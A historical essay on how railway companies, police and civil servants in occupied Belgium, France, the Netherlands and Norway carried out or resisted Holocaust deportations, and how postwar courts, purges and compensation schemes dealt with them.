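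## How did railway companies carry the deportees, and how did they answer for it?

The Arrow Cross made the Jews of Budapest walk to the border partly because it could no longer get enough trains. Almost all deportees from France, Belgium and the Netherlands left by rail. Each country's national railway company (SNCF, SNCB and Dutch Railways) took them as far as the German frontier.

The best evidence on how railway companies carried the deportees comes from Belgium, where the Senate and the government commissioned a study from Nico Wouters, the head of CegeSoma. For *La SNCB et les déportations*, Wouters (2023) had to rely mostly on instructions and scattered files, because railway staff routinely destroyed the papers for each train soon after it ran.

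### How a train left Malines

When the camp at Malines held enough prisoners, its administration told the Jewish section of the Sipo-SD in Brussels. The section had Berlin confirm a date and then ordered a special train from the German railway directorate in Brussels. Under an instruction of July 1941, the Germans approved such orders and passed them to SNCB. Its dispatching office gave the train a number, drew up the timetable and notified the stations along the route. Once all the stations had confirmed, a stationmaster or depot gave the driver and the head guard their papers. The camp learned the date only two to four days ahead, but that left time to rehearse the boarding with the prisoners.

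A secret German instruction of January 1942 made Belgian heads of service personally responsible for running special trains safely and on time. Only "totally reliable" staff could work on them, and other traffic had to give way. Following this instruction, the stationmaster at Chênée, near Liège, ordered that if a special train stopped there, only he, his deputy and, if necessary, a shunting foreman could be beside it. These instructions covered all special trains, including those of senior German officials, so some of the precautions may not have applied to deportations.

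The crew was Belgian, and 15 to 20 German policemen guarded the prisoners. Wouters could name the crew of the twentieth train, which left on 19 April 1943, because resisters attacked it and the company had to file an accident report. August Buvens drove the first stretch, with Dessent as fireman and Emiel Cammaerts as head guard. Albert Dumon drove from Tienen to Tongeren. German railwaymen took over at the border, on the way to Aachen. The whole journey to Auschwitz was about 1,200 kilometres and took two to three days.

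The first nineteen trains had third-class carriages with windows, and more than 300 people escaped from them. The Germans used goods wagons for the twentieth. Larger resistance groups had rejected an attack on it as too dangerous, but three young men stopped it soon after it left Malines and freed 17 people. Another 219 jumped off by themselves. The Germans shot 26 of those who escaped and recaptured 90, whom they deported later.

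In 1976 an investigator interviewed Dumon as a man who had helped the resistance by driving slowly. The investigator didn't ask why the Germans had trusted Dumon to drive this train, or whether he had driven others.

Trains from the other two countries also changed crews at the frontier. A German transport ministry telegram of 14 July 1942, which Wouters quotes, lists the crossing points as Aachen, Neuburg and Neuschanz. Neuburg was the German name for Novéant, on the edge of annexed Lorraine, where French crews handed over the trains. Neuschanz was Nieuweschans, a Dutch border village on the line from Westerbork to Bremen.

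### Who paid for the trains

The German railways charged for deportees as if they were passengers. The fare was four pfennigs per person per kilometre, the third-class rate, halved for groups of 400 or more. Taking 1,000 adults from Malines to Auschwitz at the group rate would have cost about 24,000 Reichsmarks. A German travel agency, the Mitteleuropäisches Reisebüro (MER), handled the payments. Before the war it had organised cheap group holidays for German workers.

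In his chapter for the 2007 inquiry, Wouters assumed that SNCB received no separate payment for these trains. He has since found a list that the company drew up in October 1945, under a law requiring firms to declare what the Germans had paid them. It shows that MER had paid SNCB about 50.7 million Belgian francs. Military prosecutors had the list in their file on the company and closed the file in 1947 without investigating.

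Most of this money was probably for transport other than the deportation of Jews. MER also paid for trains carrying forced workers, and about 189,500 Belgians went to Germany as forced workers, compared with 25,843 Jews and Roma deported from Malines. Wouters could not match the payments to particular trains, but he considers it almost certain that they covered the deportations. Despite these payments, SNCB had an accumulated deficit of about three billion francs by the end of 1944. The Germans did not pay it for most of their traffic inside Belgium.

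Dutch Railways received about €2.5 million in today's money for its trains, according to DutchNews.nl (2020).

### What the directors refused to do

SNCB's director-general, Narcisse Rulot, was capable of saying no to the Germans. In February 1941 he refused to encourage his staff to volunteer for work in Germany. When the Germans introduced forced labour in October 1942, he refused to give them lists of his employees. He also hired about 25,000 people, most of whom the company did not strictly need, to keep them from being sent away. The Germans took only 3,907 of his staff for forced labour during the occupation.

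In March 1943 Rulot forbade his men to couple wagons carrying German anti-aircraft guns to Belgian trains, and his legal advisers agreed that doing so would be direct participation in military operations. A few weeks later he received the accident report on the twentieth deportation train, which described the train as a "transport of Jews". Wouters found no sign that Rulot or his fellow directors ever protested about such trains or even discussed them.

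The directors probably did not know about the gas chambers, but they could have known who was on board. Gaston Schuind, the secretary-general of justice who had left the gendarmes' questions unanswered in 1941, protested to the military administration on 14 and 16 April 1943 against the deportation of small children and old people. He pointed out that the old people could hardly be going to Germany to work. Almost no other senior Belgian official protested about the trains like this.

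Wouters argues that SNCB stayed silent because of how it classified the deportation trains. In 1940 it had accepted "military trains" in order to keep Belgian traffic moving, and when the deportations began it counted them in the same category, so no one had to make a new decision. He doubts that hostility to foreign Jews is needed to explain the silence, because the company was equally passive about trains carrying Belgian resisters and forced workers. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Rulot noticed at once when a German order threatened his own employees, so the silence may also reflect the fact that the deportees did not work for him.

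The staff did no more than the directors to stop these trains. Wouters found no file on anyone who refused to work on one, though lost records may have contained a few cases. He did find a few cases of drivers refusing German military trains. They were suspended for a month without pay, severely reprimanded and transferred. This was a serious penalty for a poor family, but less severe than prison, and many drivers may have expected worse. The best-known refusal in France is Léon Bronchart's. He would not drive a train of political prisoners from Montauban in October 1942.

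Many Belgian railwaymen did resist the occupation. After the war the Belgian authorities recognised 6,799 SNCB employees as resisters, almost 7 per cent of the workforce, and the company counted 3,193 acts of sabotage. By the spring of 1944, 70 per cent of drivers were off sick, according to a German letter. The resistance concentrated on the transport of troops, ore and munitions, and it thought guarded prison trains too risky to attack.

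### The Dutch strike of September 1944

On 17 September 1944, four days after the last train of Jews left Westerbork, the Dutch government in London ordered a national railway strike by radio. It wanted to hinder German troop movements during the Allied airborne landings at Arnhem. About 30,000 railwaymen struck for almost eight months, until the end of the war.

In *Dutch railroad reckons with Holocaust shame 70 years later*, the historian David Barnouw says that for decades many Dutch people regarded their railways' wartime record as heroic because of the 1944 strike. Before the strike, the company had carried some 107,000 Jews towards the border, and the Dutch government-in-exile in London had never called a strike to stop those trains.

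The strike shows that railwaymen could refuse together, but conditions for refusing were much better than in 1942. Their government had given the order and promised to keep paying them, and Allied troops were already in the country. Belgium came close to a similar strike. Rulot drew up a plan in February 1944, and in March the government in London agreed to guarantee the pay of 80,000 staff. The Germans had arrested Rulot by then, and the Allies advanced so quickly that summer that they no longer wanted a strike. On 24 August, with liberation days away, SNCB's directors finally refused to run German military trains, citing "legal and moral" reasons.

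### Could the companies have refused?

The companies argued that they worked under military command and had to keep food and coal moving. For Belgium in 1940 this is convincing. The Germans took over much of SNCB's management, whereas they supervised most Belgian offices from a distance. When the personnel director asked about a collective resignation, a legal adviser replied in March 1941 that it would be pointless because the Germans would force the staff to work. The Dutch strike later showed that the fear of hunger was justified, as the Germans retaliated by blocking food shipments to the western cities, which contributed to the famine of the following winter.

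By the summer of 1942, when the trains to Auschwitz began, SNCB was in a stronger position because the German directorate had fewer men and depended more on Rulot. He stayed in office for sixteen months after refusing to help with forced labour. Wouters suggests Rulot could have offered to curb sabotage if the Germans excused Belgian crews from certain trains. Wouters doubts the Germans would have agreed, but thinks a firm refusal might have slowed the deportations, since similar refusals had forced the Germans to spend time negotiating and to do some of the work themselves.

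The food argument is also weaker for deportation trains than for a general strike. Only 28 trains took Jews and Roma from Malines in two years, and the railway company could have objected to those while running all the others. The Germans might still have punished the company, but they had not stopped Belgian rail traffic over the forced-labour lists or the anti-aircraft wagons.

Requisition is a poor legal defence. Article 52 of the Hague Regulations allows an occupier to demand services only for the needs of its army, and the army had no need to send children and old people to Poland. Wouters argues that the payments also weaken the companies' claim that they were compelled. The payments are weaker evidence than the lack of protest, because under the same article an occupier should, where possible, pay for what it requisitions.

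### The purge and the long silence

After the liberation, SNCB investigated 2,985 employees for unpatriotic conduct and dismissed 730. Its official scale of penalties listed 21 kinds of misconduct but did not include running trains for the Germans. Rulot received a severe reprimand, and the company kept him on its payroll without work until he retired in 1948. Wouters found only two passing references to deportations in tens of thousands of pages from the investigations of Rulot and the secretaries-general. Rulot did not mention the deportations in his long written defence.

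The company preferred to commemorate its many resisters. Honouring them helped reunite a divided workforce, but it also made it easier to avoid awkward questions about the special trains. These questions mostly came up from the 1990s onwards, when few of the people who had run the trains were still alive.

### France: the Lipietz case and the 2014 agreement

In June 2006 an administrative court in Toulouse ordered the French state and SNCF to pay a total of €62,000 over the transport of Georges Lipietz and his half-brother from Toulouse to Drancy in May 1944. Both had survived because the Allies reached Paris before the Germans could deport them. The court noted that SNCF had never protested against such transports. The company had also charged third-class fares for people in goods wagons and continued to demand payment after the liberation.

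SNCF appealed, and in March 2007 a court in Bordeaux overturned the ruling against it, holding that administrative courts had no jurisdiction over the company. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, confirmed this in December. The state had not appealed, so the judgment against it stood. The higher courts never decided whether SNCF had been free to refuse. According to Jewish News' *Netherlands' rail company to pay reparations to Holocaust survivors*, SNCF has expressed regret but maintains that it had no effective control over its operations under the occupation.

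Survivors had also sued SNCF in the United States, where some politicians wanted to keep it from winning rail contracts. In December 2014 the French and American governments agreed that France would pay $60 million for deportees and relatives whom its own compensation schemes did not cover. In return, the United States promised to protect France and SNCF from further lawsuits over the deportations. SNCF did not contribute to the $60 million. The agreement has been in force since November 2015.

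### The Netherlands: individual payments

Dutch Railways apologised in 2005 but refused to pay compensation. It agreed to pay in November 2018, after Salo Muller, a war orphan and former physiotherapist for the football club Ajax, took legal action (Euronews, 2019). A committee under Job Cohen, a former mayor of Amsterdam, presented a scheme in June 2019. Survivors would receive €15,000, widows and widowers €7,500, and children of victims €5,000 or €7,500.

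The committee used a new Dutch law on emotional loss as a guide for the payment amounts, according to NL Times' *Dutch railway to pay tens of millions to Holocaust survivors, families* (2019). It acknowledged that the scheme paid nothing for people who had died without leaving a partner or children. Some of the worst losses, in which whole families had died, therefore led to no payment.

By February 2020, the company had paid €32 million and rejected some 700 claims for lack of evidence, DutchNews.nl reported. It had received 7,600 claims by the deadline that August.

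Dutch Railways paid compensation before anyone had studied its wartime transports as a whole. It is now financing such a study by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war and genocide research. According to NIOD's *The Dutch Railways during World War II*, the study runs from 2024 to 2026 and its subjects include the management's attitude to the Germans. Until the results are available, comparisons between the Dutch directors and Rulot will remain tentative.

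### Belgium: an apology without compensation

Belgium began with research. After Wouters presented his report in December 2023, the government appointed a panel, the Group of Sages, to recommend next steps. In January 2025 the panel made thirty recommendations, mostly on education and remembrance, and called for an official apology from SNCB. It also suggested that the company consider requests from Roma to use its land.

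The panel opposed compensation, with one member dissenting, according to Ynet's *Belgium refuses to compensate Auschwitz survivors deported via national trains*. The panel argued that the Germans had controlled SNCB more tightly than the French or Dutch railways. Wouters's findings support this for 1940 but much less for 1942, when the deportations began and Rulot had more room to bargain.

On 24 January 2025, SNCB's board agreed to apologise, subject to the state's approval, according to *NMBS / SNCB to apologize for involvement in WWII deportation transports* (2025). The company's museum in Brussels showed an exhibition about the occupation from September 2025 to June 2026. In *La SNCB occupée*, Van Praag (2026) praises the exhibition's historical rigour but finds the panel's proposals on reparation brief and evasive. In April 2026 he still described the apology as a commitment.

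That summer the Nico Gunzburg Foundation, a Jewish organisation, took the dispute to court. It is suing the Belgian state and the national railway for compensation and official recognition that both were complicit in the Holocaust, according to NEWSru.co.il's 3 August report, *Еврейская организация подала в суд на королевство Бельгия за соучастие в Холокосте* (2026).

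## What happened to officials who refused or obstructed?

Nico Wouters found no record of a Belgian railwayman who refused to work on a deportation train, but a few policemen did refuse to round up the people to be deported. An unwilling policeman or civil servant could openly refuse the order, leave his post by resigning or going into hiding, or stay and secretly hinder the work. The historian Hinke Piersma divides Dutch police resisters in much the same way, in a study that the police commissioned and paid for. According to Bakker, she found only a handful who refused openly.

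### Open refusal in the Netherlands

Jan van den Oever, an Amsterdam police inspector, refused to fetch Jews in August 1942, convinced that they had reason to fear for their lives. His refusal probably saved no one, since his chief could send other officers. The force dishonourably discharged him. He returned after the war but soon left because the force barely tolerated him. In 2008 a new Amsterdam police station was named after him.

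That November and December, the police commissioners of Tiel and Velp refused to help arrest Jews. So did the chief constables of two villages, Elst and Nunspeet, and a senior constable in Kampen. All five lost their jobs.

The largest protest took place in Utrecht in February 1943. Six policemen told their chief, G.J. Kerlen, they would refuse to fetch Jews for the German police. Kerlen threatened to dismiss them. The next morning he ordered everyone in the force to declare by noon whether they objected to the arrests, and about 180 people did. He then called a meeting and persuaded most of them to back down. Fifteen held firm, and most of these immediately went into hiding. Two colleagues arrested one of the fifteen, the chairman of the former police union St Michael, and handed him over to the German security police. In September a resistance fighter, Truus van Lier, shot and killed Kerlen.

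Kerlen could easily have replaced six men, but dismissing 180 would have left him badly short of staff. He didn't have to dismiss that many, because more than nine in ten of the objectors had given in by the end of the meeting. The Leiden professors of 1940 had agreed in advance how many of them would need to refuse, whereas the Utrecht policemen had half a day and each had to answer for himself. Bakker mentions no arrest that the policemen's protest prevented.

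Four Catholic police inspectors in Rotterdam who had orders to arrest about 25 Jews looked for support outside the police. With their commander's knowledge, they asked their bishop, through his secretary, whether they could obey. The bishop advised that in principle they could not and should try to get out of the order. If that failed, and the order really concerned only about 25 people, they could go ahead.

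In Grootegast, a village in the north of the Netherlands, the military police received orders on 9 March 1943 to take the last Jews of the area to Groningen railway station. According to Yad Vashem, the men first made the excuse that the Jews were ill and produced a doctor's statement. When their superiors insisted, they refused outright. The commanders questioned them one by one, threatened them with a concentration camp and gave them time to reconsider. None changed his mind, so they had to hand in their weapons and were sent to the Vught concentration camp in the south.

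Bakker counts four men, whom the Germans later moved to camps in Germany, where two died. The Jerusalem Post counts twelve refusers. One of them, Henk Drogt, escaped before the arrests and joined the resistance, helping Jews in hiding and smuggling Allied airmen to the Belgian border. The Germans caught him in August 1943 and executed him in April 1944, at the age of 24. The prison's register of deaths lists him as a policeman who refused to arrest Jews, but he had also done months of resistance work. Neither Bakker nor Yad Vashem records whether the Jews of Grootegast escaped.

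Eight days after the Grootegast order, O.W. van der Wal, an inspector in Leiden, refused to help clear the city's Jewish orphanage. The authorities arrested him but later released him. O.P. Rozemeijer, a constable who also refused, died in Buchenwald in 1945 after a later arrest.

### The general and the police chief in Lyon

General Pierre Robert de Saint-Vincent, the military governor of Lyon, was the most senior man in France to refuse openly. In late August 1942 he would not give the prefect troops for the operation against foreign Jews. Vichy removed him at once, and he spent two years in hiding, according to the Comité français pour Yad Vashem's *L'exemplarité du général Pierre Robert de Saint Vincent* (2020). He had helped to found Amitié Chrétienne, a Christian group that hid Jewish children in Lyon that August, and his grandson thinks he drew the strength to refuse from it.

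The operation went ahead without his troops. It brought 1,016 people from ten departments to a camp at Vénissieux, outside the city. Commissions of officials and of Jewish and Christian aid workers reviewed the prisoners' cases there to decide who was exempt. These commissions and other rescue efforts inside the camp saved 471 people from deportation, including 108 children. The remaining 545 went to Drancy, and most were on trains to Auschwitz by 9 September.

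The regional police chief took part in this screening. A commission member thought he was quite glad to see people released, since he made few difficulties and mostly asked for details to be checked. But when the aid workers pleaded for every prisoner, he told them that this could not go on. He said that he had orders from Vichy and that anyone paid by a government had to carry out its orders.

He probably did more to get people released than Saint-Vincent's refusal did, but he also sent 545 people to Drancy. The Comité français pour Yad Vashem remarks that he would have a statue today if he had refused. Vichy might also have replaced him within days, and a stricter man could have emptied the camp, though there was very little time to find a replacement before the trains left.

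### Resigning and going into hiding

J.A.H.J.S. Bruins Slot, mayor of the small municipality of Adorp in the northern Netherlands, realized in 1941 that he would have to help with unacceptable measures if he stayed, so he resigned. Few other mayors did. When mayors asked Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, for advice, he told them all to stay in office for the sake of good administration.

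Most of the policemen who left did so later, and not always by choice. By the autumn of 1942 the authorities had forced out 350 to 400 as anti-German, many of whom had never had to decide whether to arrest Jews. The authorities also had to replace several hundred of the 1,200 military policemen. Hanns Rauter, the SS commander in the Netherlands, estimated that another 600 policemen went into hiding between July 1943 and February 1944. Bakker puts the total of these losses at about 5 per cent of the Dutch police.

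An official who left no longer had to take part, but he could no longer warn anyone, and a more willing man could take his post. Most of the policemen who went into hiding left too late to affect the deportations much, since the Germans had nearly finished them by the autumn of 1943. The same was true in France, where Yad Vashem France dates the first desertions to the maquis, the rural armed resistance bands, to the spring of 1944. The Paris police went on strike on 15 August 1944, two days before the last deportation train left Drancy.

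### Quiet obstruction

Some Dutch mayors stayed in office to sabotage German measures. J.J.G. Boot, mayor of Wisch in the east of the country, let his staff secretly work against the occupier and encouraged policemen to warn people who were about to be arrested. L. Rasterhoff, the town clerk of Sneek and later its mayor, thought he should stay as long as he could steal stamps, hide weapons and intercept letters from people who were betraying Jews. Bakker adds that no large effects of such work are known. That may be partly because it left few traces.

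Policemen had more direct opportunities to obstruct. Some Dutch constables falsely reported that nobody was at home. Samuel Esmeijer, a police clerk in Driebergen, warned people whose arrest orders he had seen. He died in a gunfight while trying to free captured resistance members, not because of the warnings. Pierre Moucot, an inspector at the Charpennes police station near Lyon, made false papers, passed on the dates of roundups and rescued about thirty children, according to Viva Magazine (2015).

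The best result came in Nancy, in eastern France, in what Perrin (2018), in *La transgression dans les années noires*, calls the country's only case of collective disobedience by a police department. On 18 July 1942, the day after the Vel d'Hiv roundup, the authorities in Nancy completed a plan to arrest between 350 and 385 foreign Jews the next morning. The police's Foreigners' Bureau, under Édouard Vigneron, had to carry out part of the plan. Its men had registered these families and handed out their yellow stars, so they knew where each family lived.

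They spent the evening and night warning the people on the list. On Sunday morning the police found almost nobody, and eventually arrested 32 or 33 people in Nancy, about 9 per cent of those listed. None of those arrested came back from Auschwitz. In Paris, where individual policemen and the Jewish communist resistance had spread warnings, the police had still caught more than a third of the people they were looking for, who numbered 35,000 by Laurent Joly's estimate.

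A warning was useful only to people who had somewhere to go, and the policemen also helped people find shelter. The Quenet-Kön family had just returned from Paris and were staying with Vigneron's partner when Charles Bouy, one of Vigneron's men, warned them and took them to his own house. Several other households later sheltered them. The police gave the father, Aron, an identity card that left out the word "Jew" and changed his first name to Arsène. Vigneron travelled to Paris with him to fetch belongings from the family's sealed flat, and also found a cathedral organist to take in one of the boys.

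Perrin counts eight policemen in the operation, and Yad Vashem France counts seven. Most had already been making false papers for escaped prisoners, foreigners without permits and Jews, working alone or in pairs and mostly without telling the others. Three had fought in the First World War. Vigneron was a devout Catholic, and Charles Thouron was a former steelworker and trade unionist. Later accounts differ on what the policemen had known. Pierre Marie said in 1982 that they had understood the arrests as "the beginning of the end" for the Jews, while Thouron's widow said that she and her husband had known nothing of what happened to the deportees and that the discrimination itself was reason enough to act.

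Almost all of this account comes from later testimony by the policemen, their relatives and the people they saved, because the personnel files are missing. But the number of arrests is well established, and it is hard to explain unless nearly everyone on the list was warned. It is less clear how many of those who escaped that day survived the war.

The Nancy case also makes it harder to judge officials who stayed in office. The policemen could warn the families because they had spent almost two years registering them. Defenders of the lesser evil argued that officials could limit harm by staying, and these policemen did so by using their position to stop the arrests.

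### Penalties and fears

The penalties for open refusal grew harsher over time. The Dutch policemen known to have refused in 1942 lost their jobs, as did Saint-Vincent. From February 1943 refusers faced arrest, and several went to camps. Bakker names or counts fewer than thirty refusers, too few to prove a rule, but the change is clear. A policeman had good reason to fear a concentration camp in March 1943, but dismissal was the more likely penalty in August 1942, when the Amsterdam police were about to start their evening arrests.

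Policemen at the time could hardly have known this. Refusals were rare and nobody publicised them, so a constable had few examples to go by, whereas everyone had heard of the camps. Superiors sometimes encouraged fear of the camps, as when Erich Holm threatened to send Antwerp policemen to Breendonk. Nobody there tested the threat. Dismissal was also serious for a man with a family and no other trade. In Utrecht, it was the only penalty Kerlen is known to have threatened.

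French officials could also lose their jobs under a law of 17 July 1940, which allowed Vichy to dismiss any who did not give satisfaction. In September the government removed a first group of 2,200 people, some of them policemen. On 22 August 1942, before the roundups in the unoccupied zone, René Bousquet told the prefects to report officials whose indiscretion, passivity or ill will had made their task harder, in order to prevent a repeat of the leaks in Paris.

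Men who obstructed quietly often escaped punishment. In Nancy both the French and the German authorities saw at once that the roundup had failed because of someone inside the police. But the police commissioner, the regional police chief and the mayor did not mention this in their reports afterwards, and complained instead of unfilled posts. By 22 August the Germans had arrested Vigneron for issuing irregular identity cards. But in June 1943 the regional police chief gave Vigneron's colleague Marcel Gaillot an excellent assessment, though Gaillot had helped to found a resistance movement two years earlier.

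Obstruction became more dangerous if someone found proof of it. Several of the 54 French policemen and gendarmes whom Israel has honoured for saving Jews were deported and died. Officials who obstructed also lived with the risk for months or years, while those who refused openly usually learned their penalty within days.

### What made refusal effective

Refusing early was less risky and could have helped more people. By the time the Grootegast men refused, the Germans wanted only the "remaining" Jews of the district. But even in 1942, the Germans had others who could make the arrests. When Amsterdam's regular police grew reluctant that autumn, units of Dutch Nazis took over much of the work. A mass refusal in the Netherlands would therefore probably have slowed the arrests without ending them, but a delay of weeks mattered greatly to people looking for a hiding place.

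Whether resistance worked depended more on the attitude of the man in charge than on how many people took part. In Utrecht, 180 objectors achieved nothing against a hostile chief, while in Nancy eight men helped most of the people on an arrest list escape because the head of their department led them. The Brussels mayors protected an entire police force from German requests by answering for it themselves. When German troops took over the Italian occupation zone in south-eastern France in September 1943, the French authorities refused to help hunt for Jews there, and the Germans had to do it alone.

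An official who openly refused without a superior's protection mostly just avoided taking part himself. Colleagues took over his work, as they did on the Dutch railways when a man turned down a shift. J.W. von Meyenfeldt, an Amsterdam inspector, tried to change that in March 1943 by circulating an appeal to stop taking part in the roundups, and he had to go into hiding.

### Why compulsory labour met more resistance

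Many more people defied the Germans over compulsory labour in Germany than over the deportation of Jews. More than 350,000 Dutch men went into hiding to avoid labour service. About 28,000 Jews hid from deportation, and the authorities caught nearly 12,000 of them. Loe de Jong, the leading Dutch historian of the occupation, wrote that the Jews had come "onto the market" for hiding places too early. By the time a large network of helpers existed, the Germans had already deported most of the Jews.

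De Jong's point about timing explains a good deal. In 1943 a German defeat looked likely, and people were more used to helping others hide. It was also easier to hide a young man on his own than a family, and he had no J on his identity card.

But timing cannot explain why the same officials treated Jews and Belgian workers differently in the same months. In the autumn of 1942, the head of the Belgian railways shielded his staff from the labor draft while his company ran the trains that deported Jews from Malines. That same autumn, the Antwerp prosecutor, who had ignored the roundups of Jews, stopped the police from arresting Belgian workers.

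The labour draft took men whom officials knew, such as their sons, neighbours and staff. Most Jews had by then disappeared from officials' daily lives. The dismissals had removed Jewish colleagues from the ministries and town halls, and in Belgium and France most of the Jews the police arrested were foreigners. A policeman who took a local man away to work in Germany also had to go on living among the man's relatives.

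Jacqueline Picard, a clerk of about 18 at the Treasury office in Nancy, began forging identity cards when a colleague's fiancé needed papers to avoid the draft. She bought blank cards in a department store, filled them in on the office typewriter, and stamped them with a stamp that a friend had taken from the town hall where her father was mayor. Word spread, and Picard made about fifty cards.

She told Perrin in 2017 that she had acted out of friendship, without planning to resist, and had thought quite well of Pétain at the time. When the Germans questioned her and then had her followed for more than a month, her superior arranged a job for her in Paris and kept her name off the staff list. Officials who helped someone avoid the labour draft could often count on this kind of protection, but Van den Oever and the Grootegast men had none.

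Many officials nevertheless helped run the labour draft. Amsterdam's police kept order when the Germans took Dutch people for forced labour, according to *Dienaren van het gezag*, a review of the historian Guus Meershoek's study of the force. In Nancy, the prefect summoned 2,300 young men to the town hall for medical examinations on 1 and 2 March 1943 (Ville de Nancy, 2024). On the second morning, German police began rounding up men in the city's streets.

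## How did courts judge officials who said they had only administered?

During the occupation, many officials had resisted forced labour more than the deportation of Jews, and Dutch investigators made much the same distinction after the liberation. According to Bakker, the only officials the Netherlands punished for carrying out anti-Jewish measures were a group of policemen who had hunted Jews violently. Courts and purge boards in other countries also mostly asked whether a man had betrayed his country, joined a Nazi party or behaved brutally. No major trial centred on the routine work of persecution until 1997, when France tried Maurice Papon.

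### The Dutch purge

The central purge office received about 30,000 files on public employees, including 5,600 on the police. By April 1946 the authorities had dismissed 10,558 officials. NSB mayors lost their posts automatically, and reviewers judged the other mayors partly on how useful they would be after the war. The reviewers did not consider the Aryan declaration, the registration of Jews or the seizure of their property, and they considered arrests only where policemen had committed excesses. The policemen convicted by the courts had typically robbed, blackmailed or beaten people.

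Jacob Lentz, who had run the population registers, went to prison for three years for registering people for forced labour and helping to introduce a ration card meant to cut off the resistance's supplies. His conviction did not mention the register of Jews. The work was similar in each case, so the court cannot have considered record-keeping too remote from the harm to be a crime.

The secretaries-general fared better. R.A. Verwey of social affairs lost his post for helping to send Dutch workers to Germany, but not for sending almost 8,000 Jews to labour camps inside the Netherlands. The government dismissed Karel Frederiks for weakening resistance to the Germans, but made the discharge honourable on the grounds that he had prevented much suffering by staying. The government thanked Max Hirschfeld generously when he left, and he later helped to run Marshall aid. J. Donner, a Supreme Court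 judge who had signed the Aryan declaration, became the Court's president in 1946.

Bakker thinks the authorities' first priority was to preserve the administrative system. The country needed experienced officials in 1945, which helps explain why the purge was lenient. But that need does not explain why helping with forced labour counted against an official while helping to persecute Jews did not.

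### De Potter in Antwerp

Belgian prosecutors never tried Jozef De Potter, or any other Antwerp official, for the roundups of 1942. They considered a prosecution "too delicate", Van Goethem writes, especially because of the position the city's prosecutor, Armand De Schepper, had taken in a conversation with De Potter's predecessor in December 1940. De Potter had cited that conversation as his authority, so a trial would have raised awkward questions about the magistrates above him.

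Prosecutors could have charged De Potter with supplying men to the enemy, which carried the death penalty, with complicity in murder, which carried forced labour for life, or with unlawful arrest. He could not have relied on his orders as a defence, because Belgian courts had held since the nineteenth century that officials must not carry out plainly illegal orders. He might have said that he did not know the Jews would be killed. But in January 1947 a Brussels military court ruled that an informer could be guilty of causing a death even if he had not known that the person he denounced would die. Prosecutors would have had to persuade a court to apply the same reasoning to a police chief.

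Belgian judges sometimes rejected officials' legal excuses. In October 1946 a military court in Brussels criticised Alfred Destexhe, a senior prosecutor, for using the Hague Convention as an excuse. The judges said that he and the mayor of Liège should have invoked it against unjustified German demands. In 1951 a court convicted General von Falkenhausen, partly for issuing the anti-Jewish ordinances, although he too had pleaded superior orders. Belgium did not punish the police chief whose men had made the arrests.

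### Rød in Norway

Norway prosecuted Knut Rød, who had organised the Oslo arrests of November 1942 and had belonged to Quisling's party since January 1941. Rød said he had secretly helped the resistance, and that refusing the order would have exposed him and put him at risk of arrest. He also said he had done only "technical" police work, as humanely as he could.

In February 1946 a majority of the court acquitted Rød. The professional judge, Johan Munthe Cappelen, dissented because he saw no patriotic duty important enough to justify a leading part in the arrests. A higher court set the verdict aside, but in April 1948 a second panel acquitted Rød unanimously. It held that his actions had been necessary for his much more important resistance work. *A Norwegian Grey Zone*, an article on the case and on the artist Victor Lind's response to it, also attributes the acquittal to his help to the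 resistance. Rød then sued to get his police job back, won, and returned to work in June 1950.

He probably passed information to the resistance, but no credible evidence showed that he had warned any Jews. His acquittal was unusual. *Litterært landssvik* ("Literary treason") counts 1,375 acquittals in 92,805 Norwegian treason cases, about 1.5 per cent.

Georg Fredrik Rieber-Mohn, a Supreme Court judge, defended the verdict in 2007. He argued that a charge of aiding the enemy required the court to weigh everything Rød had done. This is a reasonable reading of the treason law, but it allowed Rød's services to the resistance to offset the deportation of more than 500 people. A kidnapping charge would have directed attention to the victims, but the second trial did not include one.

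The historian Olav Njølstad has raised another possibility, that Norway's defence and justice ministers influenced Rød's second trial. In March 1947 they learned that Rød was collecting information on communists, which made him potentially useful to them. Nothing proves that they intervened, and the first acquittal came a year before they learned this.

The deportations also counted for little in the Norwegian trial of Flesch, a German police chief. The court convicted him of ordering the mistreatment of Jewish prisoners, but prosecutors did not charge him over his part in the Holocaust in autumn 1942, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Jewish prisoners forced to lie in stream so Germans could cross*. Sympathy for a fellow Norwegian therefore cannot fully explain Rød's treatment.

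### Bousquet's sentence and Papon's career

In June 1949 the French High Court of Justice, which tried Vichy's leaders, sentenced René Bousquet to five years of "national degradation", a loss of civic rights. It lifted the sentence at once because of his services to the Resistance. Bousquet then had a successful career in banking. In April 1992 he faced a charge of crimes against humanity over deportations from Bordeaux, but a gunman killed him in June 1993, before any trial.

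From 1942 to 1944 Maurice Papon was secretary-general of the Gironde prefecture in Bordeaux, under the prefect, Maurice Sabatier. This was a local post, far below that of a Dutch or Belgian secretary-general. The European Court of Human Rights' *Papon v. France* (2002) describes his later career and prosecution in detail. In December 1944 a purge committee recommended keeping him in office because he had been well disposed towards the Resistance. He headed the Paris police from 1958 to 1966 and became budget minister in 1978.

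On 6 May 1981, between the two rounds of a presidential election, the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* began publishing articles about Papon's wartime conduct. Papon asked a Resistance organisation to appoint a court of honour to judge him. That December, a week after a lawyer filed the first criminal complaint, the court recognised him as a member of the Resistance from January 1943. But it concluded that, by his own principles, he should have resigned in July 1942, since no Resistance authority had told him to stay.

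### What Papon had done

Between June 1942 and August 1944, ten trains carried 1,560 Jews from the Bordeaux area towards Auschwitz, according to the judges who sent Papon for trial. The indictment covered eight of these trains and four police raids, and charged Papon with aiding unlawful arrest, false imprisonment, murder and attempted murder, all as crimes against humanity. Sabatier had delegated wide powers to him, including authority over the police, the gendarmerie, the internment camp at Mérignac and the prefecture's Jewish affairs department.

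The Council of State's *Case Papon* (2002), a later ruling on who should pay the damages, gives the clearest short account of his conduct. Papon had agreed to take direct charge of the Jewish affairs department, although this was not part of a secretary-general's normal duties. He had gone beyond his instructions so that the searches, arrests and internments would be as fast and efficient as possible. He had also tried to make four of the convoys as large as possible, and had made sure that children living with foster families after their parents' deportation could not be left out.

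### The defence

Papon argued that he had only performed administrative duties on his superiors' orders. Sabatier had told the court of honour that he accepted "full responsibility" for the prefecture's anti-Jewish repression, but he died in 1989. Papon's lawyer asked for the complete archives of the regional police chief, to establish which official had exercised which powers. The court refused in March 1998, saying the evidence it had heard made the archives unnecessary.

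Papon justified staying in his post by citing a BBC broadcast of January 1942, in which the French authorities in London told civil servants to remain at work. They were to sabotage only work that harmed the nation, and only if they could do so without risk. The judges who indicted him held that neither the broadcast, nor orders, nor duress relieved him of responsibility. They added that a man could belong to the Resistance and still help to deport Jews.

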